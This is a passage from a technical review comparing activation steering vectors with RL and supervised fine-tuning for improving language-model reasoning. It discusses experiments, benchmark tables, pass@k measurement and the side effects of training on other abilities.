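Their other results are a reason not to call any one vector the model's "reasoning direction". They trained a vector at each layer, then a second set perpendicular to the first, and so on. On a science test, the first set reached 67.5% and the eighth still reached 62.0%. In the follow-up, Sinii and colleagues tried this at two layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the perpendicular vectors performed worse than the original.

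The trained vectors also lay mostly outside the directions in which hidden states vary most. The top 10% of directions, ranked by variation, accounted for only 1% to 2% of a trained vector's squared length, compared with 10% for a random vector. When Cai and colleagues confined the vectors to the top 30%, most of the benefit disappeared. A researcher who looks for steering vectors among the directions of greatest variation will therefore tend to miss the ones that training finds.

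In RL fine-tuning runs that collapsed, the changes to the hidden states spread into the high-variance directions before the scores fell. Cai and colleagues removed the corresponding part of the gradient whenever the spread passed a threshold, and training stayed stable for 2,000 steps.

### A base model steered by a reasoning model

A single vector per layer pushes the same way throughout an answer. Venhoff and colleagues instead gave a base model several vectors and let a finished reasoning model decide when to use each. They wanted to separate knowing how to carry out a kind of reasoning step from knowing when to take it. Their method has four stages:

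1. The reasoning model writes many traces, and the program averages its hidden states over each sentence. A very small sparse autoencoder (SAE) sorts the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, and a language model names each category from examples. A category might cover checking an intermediate result or setting a subgoal.
2. The base model reads the same traces. The program marks every point where the base model would have written a different next token, and the SAE assigns the point to a category.
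3. Gradient descent finds one vector per category that makes the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's token at those points. A small network, trained at the same time, sets the strength.
4. To solve a new problem, both models read the text written so far. If they agree on the next token, the program writes it. If they disagree, the SAE picks a category from the reasoning model's hidden state, the program adds that category's vector to the base model, and the base model chooses the token.

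For example, the base model may be about to state its answer when the reasoning model would start checking its work. The program then adds the vector for checking, but the base model has to do the checking itself.

This hybrid is a tool for studying fine-tuning and can't replace it, because its vectors need training and the fine-tuned model has to run alongside the base model throughout the answer.

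Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models, called Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), learned by RL alone. Four others, the R1-Distill models, learned by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The ninth, QwQ-32B, learned by SFT and then RL. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 in per cent, then the gap recovered on MATH500, GSM8K and 1,000 other problems from MATH.

| Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | MATH500 gap | GSM8K gap | Other MATH gap |
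|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95.3% | 83.0% | 107.4% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 82.7% | 71.3% | 88.3% |
| ORZ-7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 49.7% | 87.8% | 49.1% |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8% | 93.6% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 5.7% | −3.0% | −8.5% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1.2% | −3.4% | −5.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18.3% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
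| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8% | 31.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3% | 29.1% | 16.3% |

Venhoff and colleagues report averages of about 76% for RL and 11% for SFT. The SFT average evidently includes QwQ-32B, since the four R1-Distill models alone average 8.5%.

The average for RL combines different results on easy and hard problems. The two larger ORZ hybrids recovered about 90% of the gap on GSM8K but only 49% to 60% on the two MATH sets, so about half of the improvement from RL on competition problems is still unexplained for these models. The smallest model raises the average, although RL had improved it by only 9 points on MATH500.

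The fairest comparison is at 32 billion parameters, where ORZ and R1-Distill started from the same base model and reached similar scores. At that size, the ORZ hybrid gained 20.7 points on MATH500 and the R1-Distill hybrid gained 5.4. At 1.5 billion parameters, the pairs have different base models, and the reasoning models themselves scored 58.6% and 93.4%. Venhoff and colleagues describe the two groups as having comparable performance, which isn't true at the smaller size.

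### Do the vectors do the work?

The program steered 5% to 12% of tokens for the RL pairs and 12% to 24% for the distilled pairs. Since it steers only where the two models in a pair disagree, this also suggests that RL changed the models' choices less often than distillation did.

Venhoff and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which were necessary, using ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B. The complete hybrids recovered about 77% of the gap, averaged over GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing the category at random at each point reduced this to between 20% and 28%. Using random vectors of the same length made the hybrids worse than the base models, at −28% and −13%. Steering at random positions gave −8% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one.

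These controls matter because the reasoning model could be giving away where the base model is wrong. If the base model is about to write a wrong digit, the reasoning model will probably disagree, and the program will intervene there. But the random-category control also intervenes where the models disagree, and it recovered far less, so signaling an error can't by itself explain most of the gain.

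Venhoff and colleagues also make a weaker argument, that a few vectors, used occasionally, carry too little information to specify an answer. A choice among 15 categories can carry up to 3.9 bits, so 25 choices in a 500-token response could carry almost 100 bits, while a three-digit answer needs only about 10. The categories probably don't encode answers, but the choices could carry enough information to do so.

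### Why the SFT result is less certain

The low recovery for distilled models could mean that SFT taught them new kinds of reasoning. It could also mean that the vector training failed to find good vectors, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. Vectors for several layers, or vectors that adapt more to the hidden state, might recover more.

The limit of 2,048 tokens per answer is a more specific reason for doubt, because a hybrid that learned to write like R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B would often run out of tokens before it reached an answer. In the FlowSteer experiments, even that model's correct answers averaged more than 2,048 tokens on MATH500.

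The reasoning model's own score is puzzling for the same reason. Venhoff and colleagues list R1-Distill-1.5B at 93.4% on MATH500 under this limit, while Zhuang and colleagues measured 60.8% with twice as many tokens. A lenient grader or a longer limit for the reasoning models could explain the difference. If the true score under the limit is close to the base model's 66.5%, there was hardly any gap to recover. ORZ-32B and R1-Distill-32B may also differ in answer length, so the same doubt applies to the comparison at that size.

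The problems were also nearly all mathematical. Venhoff and colleagues found the categories using a test that covers many subjects, but they still leaned towards mathematics and often included numerical calculation. The hybrids have not been shown to work on formal proofs, where the gap between a base model and a fine-tuned prover may include a lot of knowledge about Lean.

### Bringing out abilities or adding them

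The developers of early reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 argued that RL gives a model new abilities, like reflecting on its own work. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* and Venhoff and colleagues both argue instead that RL mostly brings out abilities the base model already has.

The way RL works partly supports this view. RL can only reinforce successes that the model produces. SFT can raise the probability of steps the model would almost never have written, so a model that imitates a stronger teacher may pick up methods it didn't have.

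The vector experiments also show that adding a small, fixed vector is often enough to reproduce RL's gain. Concluding that the model had the skill before RL requires assuming that a vector can only amplify what a model has learned, which the researchers call a working assumption. Experiments by Gröger and colleagues support it, since their vectors could make a model write in a new script only after it had seen enough training text.

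The contrast with SFT is harder to interpret, because a model can be hard to imitate without having gained a new ability. R1's traces differ from a base model's writing in length, tone and habits as well as in method. Cai and colleagues found that vectors fail as the teacher moves further from the student, and a teacher can be far away just because it writes differently. A fair test would compare an RL-trained and an SFT-trained model that are equally far from the same base model.

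Ward and colleagues, cited by Venhoff and colleagues, show that fine-tuning can both bring out something already in the base model and add something new. They computed a vector for backtracking from the hidden states of the base model Llama-3.1-8B. Adding it to R1-Distill-Llama-8B made that model write words like "Wait" and "But", but adding it to the base model did not. The direction existed before fine-tuning, and SFT seems to have attached a new behaviour to it. The hybrid recovered almost nothing for this same pair of models.

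Ward and colleagues also found that a rank-1 LoRA correction can recover 73% to 90% of reasoning performance. A small change can therefore recover most of this performance if it depends on the input, as a LoRA correction does.

The answer also depends on what counts as an ability. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It solves the problem in 0.24% of attempts, so it has a 91% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. If RL raises the accuracy on each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 59% of the time. Most people would say RL made an existing ability reliable.

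With 20 such steps, the base model's chance of success is about 3.5 in 100 billion, too low for any realistic number of attempts to find a solution. A model that had learned to get each step right 90% of the time, perhaps by practising on shorter problems, would succeed in 12% of attempts. It could then solve a problem that had been out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step. Longer RL runs give a model more chances to build up from shorter problems to longer ones, so a short run doesn't show what a long one can do. Measuring the share of the gain that vectors recover at several points in one long run would show whether the later gains depend more on new weights.

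## When steering does not make answers more correct

A steering vector can change the style of a model's reasoning, how often the model checks its work or backtracks, and whether its answer is right, but it can change one of these without changing the others. The RL-trained vectors were optimised for correct answers, but a vector computed from recorded hidden states may change only the style or the amount of checking and backtracking.

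### Changing style and habits

Style is the easiest of these to change. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) reports that steering Llama-3.1-8B on a set of artificial logic puzzles made verbs like "think" and "assume" 16.7% rarer and "so" 18.3% more common. The steered text reads more like a deduction, but a model can also write "so" before an invalid step. Even a vector pointing towards the style of correct solutions can make answers less accurate, as happened when researchers added their fine-tuning vectors at test time.

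Steering can also change a model's confidence. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) built a vector meant to capture whether Qwen3-8B is on the right track. On AIME problems, the model backtracked less when they added the vector and more when they subtracted it. They also asked the model whether each of 400 unfinished solutions would lead to the right answer. It answered "yes" more often for the same solutions when they added the vector.

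Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) also measured accuracy in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. Their three 32-billion-parameter models proposed an answer about eight times per trace, but about 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer. After each proposal, the researchers had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ratings.

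Adding this vector, starting at a proposal in the middle of a trace, removed about 4 later proposals and 1,300 tokens, while subtracting it added about 5 proposals and 2,500 tokens. Accuracy barely changed at the selected strengths.

In ordinary use, the positions of the proposals aren't known in advance, so the researchers also steered from the start of the trace or after 5,000 tokens. The table gives the average change over five benchmarks.

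| Model | Steered from the start | Steered after 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −2.3 points, 15.2% shorter | −0.7 points, 7.1% shorter |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.4 points, 8.4% shorter | +0.4 points, 3.0% shorter |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −1.2 points, 20.0% shorter | −0.7 points, 10.4% shorter |

On AIME 2026, steering from the start lowered Olmo's accuracy from 80.8% to 75.8%, or 6 fewer correct answers in 120 attempts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early steering makes the model overconfident at steps where backtracking would have helped.

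*VERS* (2026), which steers models away from checking their work, found a similar loss of accuracy. On 128 hard competition problems, every method tested scored lower than the unsteered model at every model size, although some of the differences could be due to chance. A 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 7.0 points at full steering strength and 5.6 at half strength. On MATH500, the loss grew with the difficulty of the problem. Skipping a check does no harm if the answer is already right, but models make more errors on hard problems that a check could catch. SEAL's gains from cutting reflection probably came partly from answers finishing within the token limit.

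### The ChainSearch experiment

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (October 2026), Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues looked for a vector that controls correctness itself. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target between 100 and 999. The player may add, subtract, multiply and divide, but can use each number only once, and every result must be a positive whole number.

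Their version, ChainSearch, also writes out the dead ends. With the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425, one trace runs as follows:

1. 6 × 75 = 450, which leaves 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450.
2. BACK, which restores the original six numbers.
3. 10 × 50 = 500, which leaves 3, 6, 10, 75 and 500.
4. 500 − 75 = 425, the target.
5. The final answer is (10 × 50) − 75.

This format lets the researchers label every step by whether the target can still be reached without going back. For example, 425 can't be reached if only 400 and 10 remain. Nwadike and colleagues say it also can't be reached from the numbers left after step 1, but it can: 10 ÷ 10 = 1, 3 − 1 = 2, 50 ÷ 2 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. This mistake is in their illustration and doesn't show that the labels in the experiment are wrong.

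A four-layer transformer with 3 million parameters answered 71% of test puzzles correctly after training from scratch, first on 6.9 million random searches and then on about 808,000 solved puzzles.

Next, they trained linear probes to predict from the hidden states whether a trace would end in a correct answer. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random successful trace above a random failed one. The probes scored clearly above 0.5, the level of guessing, early in the trace and reached about 0.94 by the end. The early signal matters more for steering, since by the end the model has already written most of its answer.

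They tested three kinds of steering vector:

- the weights of a probe
- the average hidden state for successful traces minus the average for failed ones
- a vector trained by gradient descent to make a correct final answer more likely

They added these vectors at different tokens, in different parts of the model and at different strengths. They tested 236 settings on 256 or 512 puzzles each and compared every steered answer with the unsteered answer to the same puzzle. The table shows three results, each on 256 puzzles, from the attention heads, where the directions had been most stable.

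| Vector | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 5 | 4 |
| Trained vector | 5 | 3 |
| Probe weights, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

No attention-head setting in this comparison fixed more than 5 answers. At 71% accuracy, about 74 of the 256 answers would have been wrong before steering, so the best settings fixed only about one in fifteen of them.

Nothing else helped consistently either. Choosing the heads with the clearest signal worked no better than choosing heads at random, and reversing a vector didn't reliably reverse its effect. Steering before every calculation changed more answers, but mostly for the worse. The vectors also changed the length of traces and the number of BACK steps, so they did affect the model.

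### Why a readable signal may not be a usable control

A probe can predict success from a feature that is a result of good reasoning but not a cause of it, and steering that feature won't make answers more correct. For example, part of the early signal in ChainSearch may reflect how hard the puzzle is, and adding a vector for "easy puzzle" would not make a hard puzzle easier.

Even if the model uses the signal that something is wrong, the signal doesn't specify what to do instead. In the example above, 10 × 50 is a good move, but other puzzles need different moves, so a constant vector can't supply the right one every time. Such a vector can help when many problems need the same correction, such as less rechecking.

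The signal may also share its direction with information the model needs. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied a language model that answers medical questions. Probes could detect a type of error, but steering with a fixed vector did not correct it. About 88% of the difference used to build the vector overlapped with computation needed for the task. Erasing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, so the model was using it. The probe's confidence on a question did not correlate with the effect of steering on that question (r = −0.002).

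Even without steering, a program could use a readable signal to decide when to decline to answer, as the medical study proposes, or to pick the most promising of several attempts.

### What the tiny model leaves open

ChainSearch is poorly suited to testing whether steering can bring out hidden abilities. Its model learned only one task, directly from examples, so it may have had few unused abilities. A large language model was trained on far more varied text and may have learned methods it seldom uses. The tiny model also has only four layers, so it has few later layers to turn a constant vector into different changes at different tokens.

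The trained vector's failure doesn't contradict the successes with RL. Nwadike and colleagues trained it to make a correct final answer more likely after a search the model had already written, but at test time the model had to carry out a new search. In the RL experiments, the reward was based on complete new attempts, and the vectors usually acted at every layer.

The tests could also have missed a small benefit. Steering fixed 5 answers and broke 4, a net gain of 0.4 points with a standard error of about 1.2, so a true gain of 2 points is possible. The search for a good steering strength was even less sensitive, because it used only 16 validation puzzles per setting. If steering changes 9 answers in 256, it will change on average less than one answer in a set of 16, too few to tell a good strength from a bad one.

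### Behaviour tests and reasoning tests

Experiments on larger models show a similar limit. *Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) presents a program that automatically builds steering vectors from multiple-choice questions. The most targeted version collects the questions a model gets wrong. If the model answers that London is the capital of France, the program pairs the question with "Paris" in one set and with "London" in another. The vector is the difference between the two sets' average hidden states. The program selects the layer and strength using separate validation questions.

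They tested this version and two related ones on three models, with 15 trials per task. The best version for each group of behaviour tests raised accuracy by 10.1 points on social bias, 5.2 on moral judgement and 34.8 on alignment, which covered sycophancy and TruthfulQA. The alignment gain and the starting scores cannot both be right. On sycophancy, one model reportedly started at 54% and gained 51 points, which would put it above 100%, and the other two models would also exceed 100%.

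They also tested what they call intelligence tasks, which consist of two sets of science questions and the LSAT, a law school admission test that includes logic puzzles. Each table cell gives the unsteered accuracy, then the range of changes in percentage points across the three versions.

| Test | Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 78%, +0.3 to +1.1 | 86%, about 0 | 63%, +3.7 to +7.2 |
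| ARC Challenge | 77%, −0.5 to −0.3 | 82%, −1 to 0 | 62%, +3.9 to +6.6 |
| LSAT | 51%, +0.4 to +0.9 | 46%, +1 to +3 | 32%, +2.6 to +3.8 |

Steering did little for two of the models but helped R1-Distill on all three tests, so the claim in the paper's introduction of no significant gain on these tasks is too strong. Before steering, R1-Distill scored about 20 points below the other Llama model on the science questions. If it had to pick an answer without writing its usual long trace, steering may have made up for part of that disadvantage without improving its reasoning.

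One vector can correct many errors at once if they share a cause. A sycophantic model makes the same mistake repeatedly, so the same vector helps each time. But wrong answers on the LSAT can each have a different cause. Cui and Chen suggest a related explanation, that a constant vector changes only a bias while fine-tuning can change nearly all the weights.

They also used TruthfulQA to compare steering with supervised fine-tuning in Vicuna-7B. Steering improved accuracy by 22 points on average and fine-tuning by 9. But the fine-tuned model was one other people had published, so a carefully tuned run might have done better. TruthfulQA is also one of the behaviour tests, where steering is strongest.

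### One attempt or many

Steering can also find new solutions without raising average accuracy. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) explains the usual measure, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy. If c of n attempts at a problem are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

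where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 2 correct attempts out of 8, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems without steering and 50 with steering, but solves only 35 problems both times. Accuracy is 50% either way, and the two runs together solve 50 + 50 − 35 = 65 problems.

A second unsteered run would also solve some new problems, so steering does not account for all 15 extra problems. If two unsteered runs have 42 solved problems in common, they solve 58 between them. The second attempt then accounts for 8 of the extra problems, and steering for the other 7. A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of attempts. The Lean study's 66.4% needs this check if it pools theorems from several runs.

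Extra randomness can have the same effect as steering. Suppose a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, so that pass@1 and pass@4 are both 50%. If a change gives the model a 50% chance on every problem, pass@1 stays at 50% but pass@4 rises to 94%. Researchers should therefore try unsteered sampling at a higher temperature, and with more attempts, to see how many extra attempts match the gain from the steering vector.

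*Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found this pattern on Countdown by fine-tuning models instead of steering them. The researchers trained one model to search depth-first (following one line of moves as far as it goes) and another to search breadth-first (comparing many possible moves at each stage), then split the attempts between them. Pass@1 was similar to or slightly lower than that of a single model trained on both strategies, but pass@1024 was up to 8% higher.

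Some steering methods are designed to make a model's attempts more varied. *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (2025) computes vectors that push apart the hidden states of parallel attempts, while *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) gives the attempts vectors that are perpendicular to each other.

A higher pass@k is useful only if something can identify the correct attempt. Lean can do this for formal proofs. Without a proof checker or an answer key, a vote or another model may select a wrong answer even when one of the attempts is correct.

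A comparison can also match budgets by counting passes through the model instead of attempts. *Nudging Hidden States* (2026), which steers models that reason about speech, compared steering with a vote among three complete answers. Both methods used three passes, but steering generated a full answer in only one of them. Steering scored higher on three of four models.

### Steering that depends on the state

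In September 2026, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, described a method called SPS that chooses a different vector for different points in a solution:

1. The model solves 200 practice problems, and the program finds the step boundaries where the next token is most uncertain (the top 20%).
2. At each of these points, the model writes 32 possible next steps. GPT-5.6 labels them as making progress or not, and the program drops the unclear cases.
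3. The program subtracts the average hidden state of the unhelpful steps from that of each helpful one. It sorts the starting points into 8 to 10 groups with similar hidden states and keeps 4 to 8 vectors for each group.
4. On a new problem, whenever the model reaches an uncertain boundary, the program finds the closest group, picks one of its vectors at random and adds it throughout the next step.

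The random choice makes parallel attempts differ. The table gives pass@1 and pass@4 in per cent, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. ETT is an unsteered control that raises the temperature at uncertain tokens. LED, another unsteered method, uses predictions from intermediate layers to restore variety.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | ETT | LED | SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.1 / 61.1 | 50.0 / 64.3 | 50.3 / 65.0 | 53.1 / 69.7 |
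| Qwen3-4B | 65.9 / 72.4 | 67.4 / 75.6 | 67.8 / 75.1 | 69.7 / 79.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.6 / 75.2 | 69.1 / 77.8 | 69.7 / 79.0 | 71.0 / 81.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.6 / 78.6 | 72.1 / 80.8 | 72.5 / 81.3 | 74.6 / 84.4 |

SPS raised single-attempt accuracy by 3 to 4 points and the success rate over four attempts (pass@4) by 6 to 9 points, so it did more than make answers more varied. Its lead over the other methods was clearest with 2 to 16 attempts. Half of the benchmarks have only 30 problems, which makes the averages noisy. On AIME 2025, for example, Qwen3-4B's pass@4 rose from 70.0% to 83.3%, a gain of four problems.

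Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the groups so that the vectors no longer matched the model's current state. For Qwen3-1.7B, this lowered average pass@4 over nine benchmarks by about 5% in relative terms, or roughly 3.5 points. SPS had gained 7 points over ordinary sampling, so about half of the gain remained with mismatched vectors. Some of it may come from disturbing the model at uncertain points, which a control with random vectors could test.

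In SPS, unlike in ChainSearch, the signal read by a probe helped the researchers decide where to steer. Steering worked best at the layers where the probe best separated helpful steps from unhelpful ones. SPS contrasts different continuations of the same partial solution, so the difficulty of the problem largely cancels out. It also doesn't rely on one vector to correct every kind of mistake.

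## Gains and losses on other benchmarks

A method that helps with one kind of problem may do nothing for another, or make the model worse at it. Earlier sections showed that steering features chosen on GSM8K also helped with BBH's logic puzzles, and that SEAL's vector from competition mathematics raised programming scores. Researchers have tested fine-tuned models on a wider range of tasks and found both larger gains and larger losses.

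### Steering on other contests

Cai and colleagues used RealControlBench to test whether vectors built from 160 MATH500 problems also help on other contests. They scored the models on 280 held-out MATH500 problems, then used the same vectors and settings on 40 AMC problems from 2023 and the 30 AIME problems from 2024.

For each of the 160 problems, they contrasted a correct solution by GPT-5.1 with the model's own solution, whether or not it was correct. The vectors may therefore point towards GPT-5.1's style as much as towards correct reasoning.

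The table gives the number of problems solved on MATH500 (out of 280), AMC (out of 40) and AIME (out of 30). The prompt row gives the results when the researchers asked the model for the behaviour in words instead of steering it. The attention-head method trains a probe on each head and shifts the output of only the heads with the most accurate probes.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it |
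|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 228, 24, 3 | 136, 10, 2 | 141, 5, 0 |
| Prompt | 222, 23, 6 | 146, 9, 2 | 134, 3, 0 |
| Difference of means | 235, 24, 3 | 129, 12, 3 | 141, 5, 0 |
| PCA of all states | 235, 24, 7 | 137, 11, 3 | 143, 5, 0 |
| PCA of pair differences | 232, 24, 8 | 139, 14, 1 | 139, 6, 0 |
| Probe | 236, 24, 5 | 145, 11, 1 | 143, 5, 0 |
| Attention heads | 233, 23, 7 | 133, 12, 1 | 142, 6, 0 |
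| SAE feature | not tested | not tested | 139, 5, 0 |

On MATH500, the best steering method solved 8 more problems on Qwen, 9 on Llama and 2 on Gemma, gains of between 0.7 and 3.2 percentage points. These figures slightly overstate the gains, because each comes from whichever of five or six methods had the highest test score. The standard error of a single score on 280 problems is 2 to 3 percentage points.

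The results on the other contests look erratic. No method improved Qwen's AMC score. PCA of pair differences raised Qwen's AIME score from 3 to 8 (10% to 27%), but it lowered Llama's AIME score from 2 to 1 and raised Llama's AMC score from 10 to 14. Even if Qwen solved five new AIME problems and lost none, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Qwen's five-problem gain was also the largest on AIME among 16 combinations of method and model.

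Combining the two contests, which have 70 problems in total, makes the results less noisy. For all three models, every steering method solved at least as many problems as the unsteered model, but the largest net gain was five, too small to distinguish from luck. The MATH500 score was also a poor predictor of results on these contests. With the difference-of-means vector, Llama solved seven fewer problems on MATH500 but three more on the two contests.

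Prompting was no more reliable. On MATH500, it solved one more problem than the best vector with Llama, but it lowered the score by six problems with Qwen and seven with Gemma. A different instruction might have done better.

Cai and colleagues built separate vectors for instruction following and tool use. They report no test of whether a mathematics vector harms those abilities, so these results provide little evidence about side effects outside mathematics.

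### Steering towards shorter answers

Making answers shorter reduced accuracy much more on one model. For this test, Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write a long solution to each of 64 problems from the MATH training set and then rewrite it concisely using the same method. Both versions had to reach the right answer. The vectors point from the long versions to the short ones. The table gives accuracy on all 500 MATH500 problems, with the change in average reasoning length in brackets.

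| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 80.6% | 50.6% | 48.4% |
| Prompt | 77.0% (−41.5%) | 47.2% (−29.6%) | 43.8% (−38.4%) |
| Difference of means | 81.8% (−3.2%) | 30.6% (−19.3%) | 48.4% (−1.0%) |
| PCA of all states | 80.6% (−2.0%) | 49.0% (−3.0%) | 49.4% (−1.7%) |
| PCA of pair differences | 80.6% (−2.7%) | 30.6% (−20.0%) | 49.2% (−1.4%) |
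| Probe | 81.2% (−1.6%) | 33.8% (−22.8%) | 48.4% (−2.3%) |
| Attention heads | 80.0% (+1.5%) | 51.8% (+2.1%) | 46.0% (−2.1%) |
| SAE feature | not tested | not tested | 48.6% (−1.0%) |

Two methods cut Llama's accuracy from 50.6% to 30.6%, so it solved 153 problems instead of 253. With the prompt, Llama's answers were even shorter, but it solved only 17 fewer problems. Brevity alone therefore can't explain the larger drop, and the vectors must have disrupted something else. On Qwen and Gemma, steering kept accuracy roughly the same but hardly shortened the answers. Cai and colleagues did not use a separate development set for the length settings, so even these results may be slightly optimistic.

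SEAL shortened answers without losing accuracy on the full benchmarks, but it was applied to reasoning models that often recheck their answers. Cai and colleagues switched off Qwen's thinking mode, and their other two models don't normally write long traces, so there was less repetition to remove. SEAL also differs in that it steers only at blank lines.

When a goal is easy to put into words, prompting can be far better than steering. Cai and colleagues also tried to make the models follow simple rules, such as writing only in lowercase or ending with a fixed sentence. Prompting worked 90% to 96% of the time on average, while the best steering vectors worked 28% to 39% of the time, even though the researchers gave steering an advantage by choosing its settings on the test questions.

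### When a vector can avoid side effects

An appendix to the same paper shows when a small edit can raise one score without changing another. Let a be the gradient of the score to be improved, which is the direction in which a small change to the hidden state raises it fastest. Let b be the gradient of the ability to be preserved. A small step along a vector v of length 1 changes the two scores in proportion to a·v and b·v. If b·v must be zero, the best possible rate of improvement is

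‖a‖ · sin θ

where ‖a‖ is the length of a and θ is the angle between a and b.

For example, let a = (3, 4) and b = (0, 1). Without the constraint, the best vector points along a and gains 5 per unit of length. To keep the other score unchanged, the second entry of v must be zero, so the best unit vector is (1, 0), which gains only 3. If a and b pointed the same way, no small edit could improve one score without changing the other.

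These gradients depend on the hidden state, so a vector that is harmless on one problem may cause harm on another. The calculation also ignores curvature, so its error can grow with the square of the steering strength. A vector with no side effects at low strength can therefore have them at high strength.

### Mathematics training and other abilities

Fine-tuning can also have side effects, which seem to depend heavily on the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models on mathematics, other reasoning tasks and tasks that need little reasoning. Models trained with RL tended to keep or improve their other abilities, while models trained with SFT often got worse at the non-reasoning tasks.

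The models in this survey also differed in size, data and developer, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained every model from Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. For SFT, the model imitated correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B, written with thinking mode on (long traces) or off (shorter solutions). For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. Scores are in per cent.

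| Benchmark | What it tests | Base | SFT, thinking on | SFT, thinking off | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | mathematics | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | mathematics | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA | science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
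| ACPBench | planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | questions in conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | spotting made-up content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

RL scored higher than the base model on all 12 benchmarks, while each SFT model scored lower than the base model on 7. On four benchmarks that need little reasoning, the base model averaged 45.7%. RL raised this to 53.2%, while SFT lowered it to 21.1% with long traces and 29.0% with shorter solutions.

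The answer format probably explains some of these changes. HaluEval consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing should score about 50%. The SFT model's score of 2.3% suggests that it often failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. Format may also explain why every trained model gained more than 50 points on ACPBench. Excluding ACPBench, the SFT model with long traces averaged 37.5% on the reasoning tasks, barely above the base model's 36.6%, while the RL model averaged 46.2%.

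Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain on mathematics. This index can mislead when the gain in mathematics is small. On non-reasoning tasks, the model trained by SFT on long traces lost more than the one trained on shorter solutions. Its index is closer to zero (−41, against −250) only because it gained far more in mathematics.

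They also measured how far training moved the average hidden states. On mathematics, RL moved them less than SFT with long traces did (8.5 against 19.2). On non-reasoning tasks, where the scores differed most, RL and SFT moved them almost equally far (36.9 against 38.2), so this measure doesn't explain the damage. But RL changed the models' next-token probabilities less than SFT did, and later work suggests that this matters more than the movement of the hidden states.

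### Why RL tends to forget less

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities during new training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared forgetting after SFT and RL at the same level of success on the new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. They then tested the trained models on six other benchmarks, which covered abilities such as general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming. As the model improved on the new task, its scores on these benchmarks hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics.

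The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's probabilities had moved on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence, which for probabilities q and p is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q · log(q/p)

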